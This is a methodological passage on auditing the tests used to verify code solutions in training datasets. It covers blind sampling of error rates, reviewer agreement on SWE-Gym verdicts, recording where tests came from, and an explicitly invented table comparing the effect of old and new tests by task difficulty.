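When a dataset is too large to read in full, reviewers can estimate the error rate from a random sample. If they find 20 wrong solutions among 200 that passed the tests, the true share of wrong solutions is probably between 7% and 15%. Reviewers should not know which solutions passed, since that could influence their judgement. The two researchers who checked the SWE-Gym verdicts blind agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for suspected false negatives and 0.86 for suspected false positives.

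Developers should also record where each task's tests came from, including who or what supplied the expected outputs and whether the test writer had seen a solution. If a reference solution or a test-writing model later proves unreliable, they can find the affected demonstrations without repeating the whole audit.

Pass rates by difficulty show where new tests had the most effect, but not whether that effect was good. The difficulty ratings should come from a source other than the tests, such as a contest site. The table gives invented results for a developer who added tests. At each difficulty level, reviewers read 50 solutions that the new tests had rejected and 50 that still passed.

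| Difficulty | Pass rate, old tests | Pass rate, new tests | Correct among 50 newly rejected | Wrong among 50 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 76% | 5 | 2 |
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 30 | 15 |

On easy tasks, the new tests worked as intended, since 90% of the solutions they removed were wrong. On hard tasks, they removed almost half of the correct solutions and raised the share of correct solutions among those that remained only from 65% to 70%. The developer should keep the new tests for the easy tasks and repair those for the hard ones before training.
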